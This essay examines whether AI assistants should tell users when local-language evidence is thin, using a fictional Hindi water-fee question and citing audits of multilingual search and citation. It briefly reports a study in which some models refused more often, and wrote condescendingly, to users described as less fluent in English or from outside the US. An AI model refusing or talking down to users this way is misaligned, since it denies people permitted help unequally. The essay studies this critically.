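# Should AI assistants say when local-language evidence on a question is thin?

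## How an assistant comes to answer a local question from foreign sources

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next, and most can also search the web. More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

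A local question is one whose correct answer depends on a particular place, such as its laws, offices, prices or events. Answering it often requires local-language evidence, meaning sources in the main language of the people the question concerns. But an assistant can write a fluent answer in the user's language from English or foreign sources, or from no source at all, and users may not be able to tell which from the wording. Evidence is thin when too few relevant and reliable sources exist, or have turned up, to support the answer. Whether an assistant should tell users that the evidence is thin depends partly on how it produces such answers.

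### From the question to the answer

A resident of Chandanpura, a fictional small town in Uttar Pradesh, India, asks an assistant in Hindi: चंदनपुरा नगर पालिका में नए पानी के कनेक्शन की फीस कितनी है? ("How much does Chandanpura municipality charge for a new water connection?") The town council set the fee by resolution a few months ago.

An assistant that searches the web first rewrites the question as search queries, then writes its answer from the documents it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT typically turns a prompt into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers and may send narrower queries after looking at the first results. ChatGPT also estimates the user's rough location from their IP address, so it can turn a request for restaurants "near me" into a query that names San Francisco.

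Small differences in the wording of a search query can change which sources it finds. The resident wrote फीस, the everyday loanword for "fee", while an official notice would more likely use the formal शुल्क. A rewrite that drops the town and keeps the state will bring back charges for Lucknow, the state capital. Rewriting can also change the question itself. In *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't*, Tomek Rudzki asked ChatGPT in Spanish for the best cosmetics brands. One background query was in English, and another, in Spanish, was for "global" brands, which he had not specified.

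The system also has to choose a language for each query. Rudzki of Peec AI, which sells companies data on their visibility in AI answers, analysed about 20 million of ChatGPT's background queries. The analysis included only prompts whose language matched the user's country. For non-English prompts, 43% of the background queries were in English. ChatGPT usually searched in the user's language first, then in English. Peec AI's *ChatGPT searches in English* dates the study to February 2026. Neither account gives a figure for Hindi.

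Searching in a second language is often sensible. *MARS* (2026), a project to train search agents on a Wikipedia collection split by language, tells its agents that the question's language is a useful starting point but that another language's Wikipedia may cover the evidence better. It also advises them to translate or transliterate names. But an Indian town's Hindi name can have several spellings in Latin letters, so a query for "Chandanpura" may miss a page about "Chandan Pura".

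*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents choose which languages to search in, using 200 puzzles that each require at least two. In one, the answer is the town of Čelinac, and the two clues involve a church that has a usable name only in French and a person who has one only in Serbian. The ten models' average accuracy ranged from 33.8% to 69.7%. Of the failures the researchers could classify, 65.7% happened before the agent had searched in every language it needed. That total includes 37.8% where the agent covered some of the necessary languages and stopped, 22.2% where it moved to a language that didn't help, and only 5.8% where it stayed in the question's language or fell back on English.

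Those puzzles are deliberately difficult, and finding the fee in Chandanpura may require only Hindi, so the percentages don't show how often an assistant would get such a question wrong. But they are evidence against the simple explanation that a system fails because it uses only English, since an agent can try several languages and still not notice that it hasn't tried the one it needs.

Next, a search engine matches the query against its index, a stored record of the pages that its crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) have collected. Most assistants do not build their own index. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) note in *Web search in Latin America* that language models often reach the web through search engines' programming interfaces, then reorder or filter the results by their own criteria. Pages missing from the engine's index therefore do not reach the answer.

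The search system ranks documents by likely relevance and passes only the top few to the model. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (Park and Lee, 2025) illustrates two ways to lose a relevant Korean document. It may rank below less relevant documents in a favoured language, so that the model never receives it, or the model may receive it but write the answer from the other documents. The Chandanpura council's notice could rank thirtieth, behind English pages about water charges in Lucknow, or it could make the top five and go unused.

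The model then writes its answer in Hindi and attaches citations. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) found that models are also biased when citing, favouring documents in the language of the question. Researchers use the term "language preference" for a system's tendency to rank, use or cite documents in one language above equally relevant ones in another.

The resident gets a sentence in good Hindi, such as "A new connection costs 1,500 rupees", with a link to an English property website. The website's language becomes obvious only when the resident opens the link. OpenAI advises users to open the sources and warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. But that advice is on a help page and stays the same however many pages a search finds.

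### When the model does not search

Many answers involve no search. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on. MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat*, citing the analytics company Semrush, reports that the share of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled varied between 15% and 66.3% over a period ending in February 2026.

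When a model answers without searching, it relies on patterns learned in training. For example, a user might ask what a small town charges for water. If the town council set the current fee after the training data ended, the model cannot have learned it. It might have learned an older fee, but very little text would mention one, so the model can easily give an amount typical of better-documented places, worded just like a correct answer.

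An assistant asked a question in Hindi may not draw on Indian material to answer it. In earlier studies reviewed by Kerche and colleagues, models asked in Chinese about the colour of a wedding dress frequently answered white, although the traditional colour in China is red. Models also mentioned people, places and products from the United States more often than those of any other country, even when the question was in another language. In one of the reviewed studies, web search slightly raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini on cultural questions, but it also made stereotyped answers more likely on a separate test. An assistant that answers from memory has no list of sources to describe, so the most it can truthfully report is that it did not search.

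### Language is not place

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse the language of the question, the language of a source, and the place the source comes from. An English-language newspaper in Lucknow that reports Chandanpura's new fee is a local source but not local-language evidence. A Hindi article from a foreign broadcaster is in the right language but comes from abroad. Hindi is also the main language of several Indian states, so a Hindi page about water fees may concern a town hundreds of kilometres away that has different rules. The English-language Lucknow paper is the better source for this resident.

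Rudzki gives a European example. ChatGPT commonly cited the English edition of Deutsche Welle, a German broadcaster, when asked from a Polish internet address about the best political parties.

Even within a single town, a source can be local but not in the required language. A company in Rampur, Uttar Pradesh, challenged the municipal water tax in a case that reached the Supreme Court of India. According to a summary on Indian Kanoon, an online database of Indian law, the company complained that the municipal board had published its proposals in a local Urdu newspaper when the law called for a Hindi one.

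In their study of news searches, Kerche and colleagues varied language and location separately. They asked each question in English and in the local language, with the user's location set to the United States and to the country concerned. This represents four kinds of user: a local, a tourist who asks in English from inside the country, a member of the diaspora who asks in the local language from the United States, and a foreigner. They assigned each news outlet to a country using its web domain, registration records and traffic, and classified the 500 largest outlets by hand. Because their measure works at the level of countries, a Delhi newspaper counts as domestic for a question about Chandanpura, even if its reporters know little about the town.

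### Four cases behind a thin result

Suppose the assistant's search brings back a single Hindi page, or none. Four quite different situations could lie behind that.

In the best case, the single page the search found is enough to settle the question, as the council's resolution would be. When one source has the authority to decide the matter, a short list of sources is a poor measure of thin evidence.

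The search may also miss evidence that is online, because the query is in the wrong language, the page ranks low, or the text uses an old font. One online Hindi copy of *The Uttar Pradesh Municipalities Act, 1916*, the law that governs towns like Chandanpura, has underlying text made up of jumbled Latin characters, apparently because its old font displays Latin character codes as Hindi letters. The word नगरपालिका ("municipality") is stored as "uxjikfydk". A person can read the page, but a search for the Hindi word will not match it unless the search engine converts the font or reads the page as an image.

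Local evidence may also exist online where an assistant's search can't reach it, sometimes because a website blocks foreign visitors. Abhay Rana's undated slides, *sanskari proxy*, report that many Indian government websites do this and list search engines and crawlers among those affected. eKantipur's *Why doesn't the Election Commission of India website open?* (2024) reports that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages, had been unable to save the commission's site for months. A website is eligible for ChatGPT's results only if it admits OpenAI's crawler and the crawler's published IP addresses. An Indian site that rejects foreign addresses would turn away a crawler working from outside India, even though a resident can open the same page.

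Other evidence never goes online. The English text of the Municipalities Act on India Code, the government's collection of statutes, requires a town to publish every council resolution in Hindi in an approved newspaper of the district or, failing that, of the wider division. If there is no such paper, the town must post the resolution for three consecutive days at the municipal office and the Collectorate, the district's administrative headquarters. The council also records it in a minute book. A town can do all of this on paper. Under India's freedom-of-information law (Indian Kanoon, *Section 4(4) in The Right to Information Act, 2005*), officials should take account of the local language and can inform the public through notice boards, public announcements, broadcasts and the inspection of offices, as well as the internet.

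Finally, perhaps nobody published the fee, and a clerk may quote it at the counter from habit. This is a content gap, meaning that no one has published the information in a language, or that sources in that language give much less detail than sources elsewhere. If the only published schedule of fees is in English, Hindi has a content gap even though the information is public. A missed web page and an unseen notice board are both retrieval gaps, meaning that the information exists in the language but the assistant's search did not find or use it. A better search engine could find the web page but not the notice board.

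### What the assistant could tell the user

An assistant with a weak basis for its answer could say so in four ways, separately or together. The samples are translations of what it might write to the resident in Hindi.

| Form | What it tells the user | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Source-language disclosure | Which languages the sources are in | "Both sources for this answer are in English." |
| Coverage statement | How much relevant material the search found, and in which language or from which place | "I searched in Hindi and English and found no page from Chandanpura municipality. The nearest match was a page about Lucknow." |
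| Confidence statement | How likely the answer is to be right | "I am about 40% sure that the fee is 1,500 rupees." |
| Abstention | That the assistant declines to answer, or refers the user to a person | "I can't give you a reliable figure. Please ask at the municipal office." |

Naming the source languages takes little more than checking the citations, but it can mislead readers about the quality of the evidence, because an official schedule in English may be sound and a Hindi page may be about the wrong town. A coverage statement requires a record of the queries and some judgement of which results were relevant. A confidence percentage is useful only if the system is calibrated, so that answers it gives with 40% confidence are right about 40% of the time. Abstention requires someone to set a threshold.

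An assistant that says "I found little in Hindi" is reporting the result of one search, which it can check against its own record. If it says "There is little in Hindi" instead, it is making a claim about everything anyone has published, and an empty search supports that claim only to the extent that the search would have found the material if it existed.

A search that finds nothing can be weak evidence that no Hindi text of the fee exists. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the text exists somewhere, and *r* the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an empty search, the probability that the text exists is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*). In Chandanpura, *p* is high, say 0.9, because the law requires publication in Hindi. If the search would find only three in ten such notices, an empty result lowers the probability from 90% to about 86%. If it would find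 nine in ten, the probability is still 47%. To bring it below 10%, the search would have to find almost 99 in 100 such notices, which no web search can do for notices that exist only on paper.

The assistant in this example can truthfully write that it found nothing in Hindi, but it has almost no grounds for writing that nothing exists. If the resident reads that the search found nothing, they may well ask at the municipal office, where the minute book records the fee. They have less reason to go if they read that no Hindi source exists.

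## Four answers to whether assistants should say so

The resident of Chandanpura who is told the wrong fee in good Hindi has a fair complaint, but people who agree on that propose four different remedies. Some want the assistant to disclose where the answer came from. Some would rather fix the search so that no disclosure is needed. Others want the assistant to say how likely the answer is to be right, whatever language the sources are in. A fourth group wants it to add nothing unless the user asks.

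A company can combine these remedies, for example by adding notices while it improves its Hindi search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) draw on two of them in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. In February 2026 they asked six commercial assistants 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC News reports in six languages, and all six assistants did worst in Hindi. They warn that assistants may entrench unequal access to information "without transparent acknowledgment of these limitations", but they mostly recommend improving search. The remedies conflict when an assistant has a poor search result and must still write an answer.

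### Disclose the gap

Newspapers usually print the agency's name and the city of origin with a news agency report, so a reader in Chandanpura can see that a story about water charges comes from Lucknow. An assistant blends its sources into one text in the user's own language, which suggests local knowledge that may be missing from the sources.

One of the BBC questions asked what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian. A BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, while English-language shipping reports put it at 10–12%. Suzgun and colleagues describe how models asked in Hindi answered from the English reports. The models copied their source correctly, and the two figures may differ because they cover different dates or groups. But someone who reads only the models' Hindi answer can't tell that Hindi reporting gives a different figure.

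Disclosure also lets users bring in what they know. On local matters they often have better information than the sources contain, which is seldom true when they ask about chemistry. The resident may have heard what a neighbour paid last month, or that the council raised its charges in the spring. If the assistant gives only a figure of 1,500 rupees, the resident may assume it reflects a newer rule and distrust the neighbour. If the assistant adds that the figure comes from an English property website about Lucknow, the resident can set it aside.

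This rests on a claim about autonomy, that people have a right to decide how far to rely on an answer and need the relevant facts to do so. The claim becomes more pressing as assistants improve, because people who have stopped checking answers will miss the errors that remain. Suzgun and colleagues point out that people are more likely to rely on a system that fails 5% of the time than on one that fails 30% of the time.

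The same researchers come close to this position. They write that a trustworthy system should tell users "where its information comes from". But they measure this by counting citations, and their conclusion that "making that gap visible is a prerequisite" for assistants to serve the public is about what evaluations should measure. A company could meet that demand by publishing its assistant's accuracy in each language, without adding anything to the answers. The case for notices inside the answer goes further, because the resident can learn almost nothing about this particular fee from an average for Hindi.

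Opponents can answer that assistants already disclose their sources by linking to them. When the researchers instructed the models to cite, Gemini 3 Flash included at least one link in 98.3% of its responses and GPT-5 in 97.8%, but Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 84.7%. Links are a good argument against source-language disclosure, which mostly repeats what a click would reveal, but a weaker one against a coverage statement. They show only what the search found, so the resident can't learn from them that the assistant looked for the municipality's own page and failed to find it.

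A harder objection concerns people without local knowledge. Someone who moved to Chandanpura last week, or who is arranging a connection for a parent from abroad, can't correct the figure themselves. They rely on an assistant for local facts more than most people do, and disclosure gives them a doubt they can resolve only by going elsewhere.

### Repair the search instead

If the assistant gives the wrong fee, adding that both its sources are in English doesn't correct it. The resident of Chandanpura still has to find the right amount by telephone or on foot, while someone in a well-documented city can get it from the assistant. Notices may also suit the company too well, because once it has warned its users, it can treat the error as their responsibility and has less reason to spend money on Hindi search.

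The evidence in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots* supports improving search first. Suzgun and colleagues attribute over 70% of errors to either failing to find relevant material or using a source that covered the topic but gave different details. For Hindi, they recommend better indexing of pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, higher ranking for local-language sources, and better matching of names across spellings. They expect these changes to help more than larger models would.

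Others would start with how developers build and check their systems. *Lost in translation* (2026), an article from Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators, calls on developers to form partnerships with speakers of less-resourced languages, which have little digital text available for training and search, and to review what their systems produce in those languages for accuracy and authenticity. It does not propose notices to users. It also warns that careless fixes can backfire, citing an *MIT Technology Review* report that well-meaning people have tried to narrow the language gap with machine-translated websites they could not check, and that the mistakes then entered the data used to train AI systems.

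Fixing search takes time, however, and the resident is asking today. Better ranking also can't retrieve some of the missing evidence, such as a notice on the wall of the municipal office or a page whose owner blocks AI crawlers. Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to BBC articles, GPT-5 only 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet none. The researchers think legal restrictions on the BBC's pages explain these differences as much as the quality of each company's search does.

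Some evidence also suggests that giving a correct answer and flagging a problem depend on different abilities. In a separate test in English, Suzgun and colleagues planted a false detail in questions about real news events and gave 100 such questions to each of four models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected the false detail 78% of the time but reached an acceptable answer in only 46% of cases. Grok 4 detected it 59% of the time but reached an acceptable answer in 70% of cases, because its search often found the correct facts anyway. The researchers argue that detection is useful even when the answer is wrong, because a model that flags the problem has warned the user. The test covered only four models and dealt with false premises rather than thin evidence, but the results suggest that improving an assistant's searching won't by itself improve its ability to recognise a poor search.

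Most supporters of repair could accept a notice for whatever errors remain. They would dispute how many there will be, and whether a company that has the notice will keep working on the search.

### State confidence, not language

The resident cares whether the figure of 1,500 rupees is right. The language of a source is a poor guide to that, since an official English schedule may be accurate and a Hindi page may be about the wrong town. On this view, the assistant should estimate how likely its answer is to be correct and share that estimate with the user.

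Some of the BBC results support it. For questions in Russian, two English-language sites, Wikipedia and the *Guardian*, together received 5.4% of all citations, against 2.2% for the most-cited Russian outlet. Yet the six models were almost as accurate on the Russian questions (89.9% on average) as on the American and Canadian ones (91.3%). These totals don't show whether the Russian answers that relied on English pages were as accurate as the others, but they do make it hard to treat an English source as a warning sign in itself. Suzgun and colleagues also didn't find that models that cited sources more often were reliably more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance with only six models.

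Source language can be a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong and still carry some information. Suppose an assistant answers 100 local questions, using English sources for 40 of them. It gets 10 of those 40 wrong, and 6 of the other 60. A notice on every answer with English sources would appear on 30 correct answers and miss 6 wrong ones. But answers with the notice would be wrong 25% of the time and the others 10% of the time, which a careful user might want to know. Supporters of confidence statements prefer them because good ones could identify the doubtful answers in both groups.

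OpenAI (2025) takes a similar line in its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. An assistant should express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly the less sure it is and the more harm an error could do. By default it should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and give percentages only if a user or developer asks for them. An unrequested "I am about 40% sure" would therefore depart from the Spec. However, OpenAI does not argue that stating confidence should replace language disclosure. That argument combines OpenAI's rule with findings like those on the Russian questions.

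The main difficulty is that a model can be confident about the wrong thing. Suzgun and colleagues use the phrase "smart wrong" for answers that agree with the source the model consulted but are incorrect for the question. If a model finds a clear page giving Lucknow's fee as 1,500 rupees, high confidence in its reading of the page is justified. But that confidence is of no use to the resident unless the estimate also covers whether the page concerns the right town. It is also uncertain whether stated confidence is calibrated in Hindi at all.

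Confidence statements are also harder to check and to act on. The resident can confirm that two sources are in English by opening them, but nobody can tell from a single answer whether "fairly sure" was justified. The resident can also learn where to go next from "I found no page from the municipality", but not from a level of confidence.

### Say nothing unless asked

Many facts, such as the boiling point of water at a given air pressure, don't vary by place. A Hindi speaker with a question about a programming language may be best served by its English manual. In Rudzki's figures, ChatGPT often sends English queries when the prompt is in another language. A notice about English sources could therefore appear on many answers that have nothing wrong with them, and users would soon learn to skip it, even when it mattered.

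Restricting the notice to local questions would help, but the assistant would have to recognise them, and some questions are only partly local. A single question about a painkiller can involve both how the drug works, which is the same everywhere, and its brand name, price and legal status, which depend on the country.

OpenAI has treated unnecessary caveats as a fault in its product. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026 responded to user feedback by reducing "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" that can interrupt a conversation. The company does not mention notices about language. The case for silence also includes two other arguments, about cost and about respect.

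The argument about respect is the more serious one. If notices depend on how much text exists in a language, English speakers will rarely see them, Hindi speakers will see them often and Kurdish speakers may see them nearly every time. Even if each notice is accurate, together they could teach people that their own language is the wrong one to ask in. Global Voices already sees a "cultural hierarchy" in AI that privileges the English-speaking world, though it blames the training data and the developers' priorities, not notices. Tone could make matters worse. Suzgun and colleagues cite an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which some models refused more often to answer users whose profiles described them as less fluent in English or from outside the United States, and sometimes wrote to them condescendingly. Such models might also be condescending when they tell people that the evidence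 in their language is thin.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes in a way that helps to weigh clutter against error. It puts a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. A notice works like a hedge, so it makes right answers slightly worse and wrong answers less bad. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *c* the harm the notice does when the answer is right, and *s* the harm it prevents when the answer is wrong. The notice is worth adding when (1 − *p*)*s* is greater than *pc*, or equivalently when *p* is below *s* / (*s* + *c*). If *s* is four times *c*, the assistant should add the notice whenever the answer is less than 80% likely to be right. If *s* is nineteen times *c*, the threshold is 95%.

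The ranking gives only the order of the outcomes, so it can't supply *s* or *c*. Both will differ between a question about a café's opening hours and one about the last day to appeal against a tax bill. Silence is a sensible default for the café question but a poor one for the appeal. The formula also treats each notice separately. If people pay less attention after every needless notice, *s* falls over time, and the threshold falls with it. This is a more exact version of the complaint about clutter, and it is a stronger argument against putting notices on everything than against occasional ones.

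It is hard to call silence respectful if assistants make more mistakes in Hindi, because Hindi speakers then get a less reliable service that looks just as reliable as the English one. Much of the stigma also depends on what triggers the notice. If it appears when a search has found nothing from the right place, an English speaker asking about a village in rural Ohio would see it as well as the resident of Chandanpura. The notice would also be about a failed search rather than a language. Leaving users to ask for themselves helps only those who already suspect that something is missing.

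### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec is the most detailed of the public rules. The wording discussed here dates from October 27, 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025, mainly on its treatment of teenagers, and again on August 18, 2026. The August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle unsupported premises. OpenAI acknowledges in the October text that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so ChatGPT may not always behave as the text describes.

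The best support for disclosure comes from the section on honesty, where OpenAI counts "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as lying by omission. OpenAI also wants the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and actions, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". The resident would certainly understand the figure of 1,500 rupees differently if they learned that it was for Lucknow. Leaving out this mismatch would seem to break the rule against lying by omission, but only if the assistant had noticed it, because the definition covers only deliberate omissions. If the figure came from the municipality's own English schedule, the language of the source would not change anything the resident needed to understand.

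The section on uncertainty bears more directly on thin evidence. OpenAI lists insufficient information, outdated information and ambiguity about what the user wants among the causes of uncertainty, but not the language of the sources. An assistant that uses one of the suggested phrases, "If my sources are correct", at least admits that its sources could be wrong, although the phrase gives the resident no way to judge them.

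These two sections carry different authority. The honesty rule holds unless OpenAI, a developer or the user explicitly overrides it, whereas the advice on uncertainty is only a guideline, which context can override implicitly. If a travel company builds an assistant on OpenAI's model and tells it to keep its answers short, the assistant might reasonably leave out a remark about thin evidence, but it could not treat the instruction as permission to present one town's fee as another's. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI bars localization from overriding anything above the level of a guideline, except where the law requires it. Hindi speakers therefore have the same claim to honesty as English speakers, though OpenAI does not promise them the same statements of uncertainty.

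Two of the Spec's worked examples concern places, and they lead to different conclusions. In one, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. OpenAI approves of an answer that assumes Rochester, New York, names it, and invites the user to say if they meant another Rochester. It disapproves of asking which one before answering. The resident's assistant could likewise give a coverage statement in one sentence, rather than a paragraph of warnings, by writing that the fee in Lucknow is 1,500 rupees and that it found nothing for Chandanpura.

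In the other example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer comes after a web search and gives an estimate from Worldometer, an international statistics website that draws on United Nations data. The answer that breaks the rules gives the count from Paraguay's 2022 census. OpenAI's reason, that the census figure is probably out of date, is fair, and the approved answer does name its source. But for a question about one country, the approved answer uses an international website rather than the national statistics office, with no comment on the choice.

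Elsewhere the Spec favours "reliable sources" for factual questions and calls for cultural context when the assistant describes less mainstream traditions. OpenAI's example is the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value it and mentions criticism of some of its rulings. This guidance is about fair description, which an assistant could achieve using only English sources. Together, the October rules imply a duty to disclose that evidence is weak or from the wrong place when the assistant knows this and it would matter to the user. They do not imply a general duty to state what language the sources are in.

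Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and conduct it wants from the model, and its announcement referred to "the high standards of honesty we want Claude to hold". A commitment to honesty supports disclosure where silence would mislead, as with the fee from Lucknow, but does not by itself oblige an assistant to list languages. Anthropic's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, is more specific. In the version that Suzgun and colleagues quote, Claude is to tell the user when it is "not absolutely certain" that information it recalls is "true and pertinent", and to mention that web search is available. Lucknow's fee may be true and still not be pertinent in Chandanpura. But the instruction covers what the model recalls, and a web search may return the same page about Lucknow.

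xAI also publishes the instructions for its assistant, Grok. These tell the model to look for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders". An assistant could satisfy that with English pages alone, provided that they gave every side's view. Google and OpenAI had not released the corresponding prompts for the Gemini models and GPT-5 in the BBC test, so the published instructions give only a partial picture of what companies ask for.

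The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public-service broadcasters, audited assistants' answers about the news in several markets. As Suzgun and colleagues summarise it, the audit found substantial problems with sourcing and confidence as well as accuracy. Judging sourcing separately from accuracy means that a correct answer can still fail its reader, as supporters of disclosure believe. Publishers also have their own reason to want attribution, which is to get credit and readers for their work, but a clear link would provide that without any remark about language.

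### Six points of fact

Someone who cares about both honesty and equal service could accept any of the four positions, depending on what they believe about the following.

1. How often do assistants answer local questions from English or non-local sources, and so how many people would a rule affect?
2. How much of the problem can developers repair, and how much would remain for a notice to cover?
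3. Can a system tell when it has found too little, or could it only attach the same notice to everything?
4. Is stated confidence reliable enough outside English to take the place of information about sources?
5. Are local-language sources better than the English or foreign ones that assistants use in their place?
6. When an assistant admits that its evidence is thin, do people check the answer, ignore the warning, or give up on an answer that was right?

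## How often local questions are answered from English or non-local sources

To measure this properly, a researcher would ask assistants a large sample of ordinary local questions, in the local language and from the place itself, then record each source's origin and language and whether each answer was right. None of the main audits does all of that. Two cover health, one covers same-day news and one covers British towns. They also define "local" differently, so nobody can combine their percentages into a single rate.

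### English pages behind answers in other languages

The BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues covered the widest range of assistants. Each day for two weeks, a language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions about the top stories from each of the six BBC services, in that service's language: English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian or Turkish. All six assistants answered every question with web search on, and the researchers sorted the links in the 12,600 answers by website.

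English Wikipedia received more links than any other site and was among the top three in five of the six services. Nine of the ten most-cited sites publish mainly in English, the exception being Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency. For Hindi questions, English Wikipedia ranked first, ahead of every Hindi outlet. The researchers conclude that assistants pass local journalism through an "Anglophone informational lens".

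English Wikipedia was the most cited site in Hindi answers, but it got only 3.1% of the citations. *Hindustan Times* got 2.5%, Aaj Tak 2.2% and India Today 2.1%, so the four sites together account for about a tenth of the links. The researchers report shares for the leading websites rather than a total for each language, so these figures don't show whether most links in Hindi answers led to English pages.

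Some of the English sites on the list are local. *Hindustan Times* and India Today's site are Indian but publish mainly in English. In Arabic and Russian, models cited sources that were in the local language but were not local. GPT-4o mini often cited the Arabic service of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet often used Zerkalo, a Russian-language outlet that covers Belarus, to answer Russian questions.

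The citation counts are less certain because Google's Gemini models return links that redirect through a Google address, and the researchers couldn't automatically trace these to the underlying pages. Gemini 3 Flash cited more than any other model, about four links per answer, so the website shares leave out a large group of sources.

The other problem is that every request came from a server in the United States. Search engines adjust results to the user's location, and the researchers acknowledge that a Hindi question sent from America may bring back more English pages than the same question sent from India. Real users give assistants better, though often rough, clues about their location. Device location sharing in ChatGPT is off by default, and turning it on lets ChatGPT use more specific information for questions about local news and nearby businesses.

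*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, gives a more direct estimate of the effect of language. It covered the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity (an assistant built around web search) and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results). In June and July 2026, seven annotators asked 20 questions in English and repeated three of those questions in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. They put each question to each product ten times, five as written and five with a request to list sources, which gives 90 answers for each of the six other languages.

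The researchers then examined the address of every cited page. They counted a page as suited to the language if its address ended in the code of a country where people speak that language, or contained another sign of the language, such as a language code or native script. The share of citations that were suitable was 78.4% in Japanese answers, but only 46.2% in Spanish, 42.6% in Ukrainian, 37.6% in Twi, 35.9% in Hindi and 24.9% in Nepali. In every language except Japanese, most citations apparently led to pages in another language, usually English.

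These percentages are the closest available estimate of frequency, but they rest on only three questions, not all of them local. The question about diagnosing depression is not, because doctors diagnose it in much the same way everywhere. "What crisis resources are there for suicidal thoughts?" is local, because a person in Kathmandu needs a telephone number that works in Nepal. The published percentages pool all three questions, so they don't give a separate rate for local ones. Like the BBC test's servers, the annotators were also in the United States, so a helpline in Chicago might have been a sensible result for them.

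### The same question in another language

Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, used a commercial service that sends searches to Google as if from a chosen country. They took the ten most popular searches on each of 12 health topics, including diabetes, abortion and acupuncture. In May 2026 they ran these 120 searches in English in 11 countries and recorded the sources of any AI Overview. For China, where Google is blocked, they used the search engine Baidu.

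For English searches, the share of citations from the user's own country was 48.2% in Australia, 41.3% in the United Kingdom, 33.7% in the United States and 27.7% in Canada. It was much lower in Singapore (11.5%), Norway (8.5%), India (2.3%) and Nigeria (0.2%). Zha and Chang then repeated the searches in four Asian countries, using a language other than English.

| Country | Local share, English search | Local share, other language | Increase |
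|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% | 3.5-fold |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% | 3.5-fold |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% | 9-fold |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% | 13.5-fold |

The multiples exaggerate the differences between countries. South Korea has the largest multiple because its local share started near zero, and its final share was still the lowest of the four. In percentage points, the gains range from about 29 in Singapore to 41 in Japan. Language therefore had a large effect in all four countries, with the country and the question held constant.

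Zha and Chang describe the second language as each country's official or native one, but they translated the searches only into Chinese, Korean and Japanese. The Malaysian searches were apparently in Chinese, although the national language is Malay, and Chinese is only one of Singapore's four official languages. The results for Japan and South Korea avoid this problem. The researchers ran no searches in Hindi, Yoruba or Norwegian, so the very low figures for India, Nigeria and Norway apply only to people who search in English.

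In these results, a person in Seoul who asks in English is far less likely to get Korean sources than one who asks in Korean. People who ask in English deserve more attention than they usually get, because debates about language and AI tend to focus on someone who asks in Korean and gets an answer from English pages. Telling the person who asked in English that the sources are in English would be useless, since they would expect it. They would learn something from a statement about which places the sources cover, such as "I found no Korean health authority on this."

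Many of the 120 searches were probably not local questions. A good page about the causes of high blood pressure is useful in any country, so a low share of local sources does no harm for that search. The audit also includes topics where the law matters, such as abortion, but its analysis by topic measures only the combined share of local websites and American and international institutions. A low share for abortion could therefore mean fewer local sources, fewer American ones or fewer from the World Health Organization.

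### Why counting web addresses understates local sources

Zha and Chang judged whether a source was local mainly by the country code at the end of its web address, such as .in for India or .jp for Japan. This method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but many local organisations use .com or .org. An Indian hospital with a .com address would count as foreign in an Indian search.

Zha and Chang's own data contain an example. YouTube was the most-cited site for health searches in the United States and many other countries, and the channels Google cited most often included MedSurge India and those of two Canadian health organisations, UHN in Toronto and Horizon Health Network. All of their videos are on youtube.com, so none could count as local to India or Canada. The American figure follows a different rule, because few American sites use a country code. For the United States, Zha and Chang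 counted government and university addresses, plus a short list of well-known institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. The American 33.7% and the Indian 2.3% therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. They first counted only pages with a suitable country code, then added pages on other domains whose addresses indicated the right language.

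| Language of question | Country code only | Country code or sign of the language |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Ukrainian | 31.1% | 42.6% |
| Hindi | 11.8% | 35.9% |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| Nepali | 3.9% | 24.9% |
| Twi | 2.5% | 37.6% |

The figure for Japanese hardly changes, because Japan has many health pages under its own country code. For Twi, the second figure is 15 times the first. Using country codes alone would have meant classifying 97.5% of the sources for Twi questions as unsuitable, even though more than a third were apparently in Twi.

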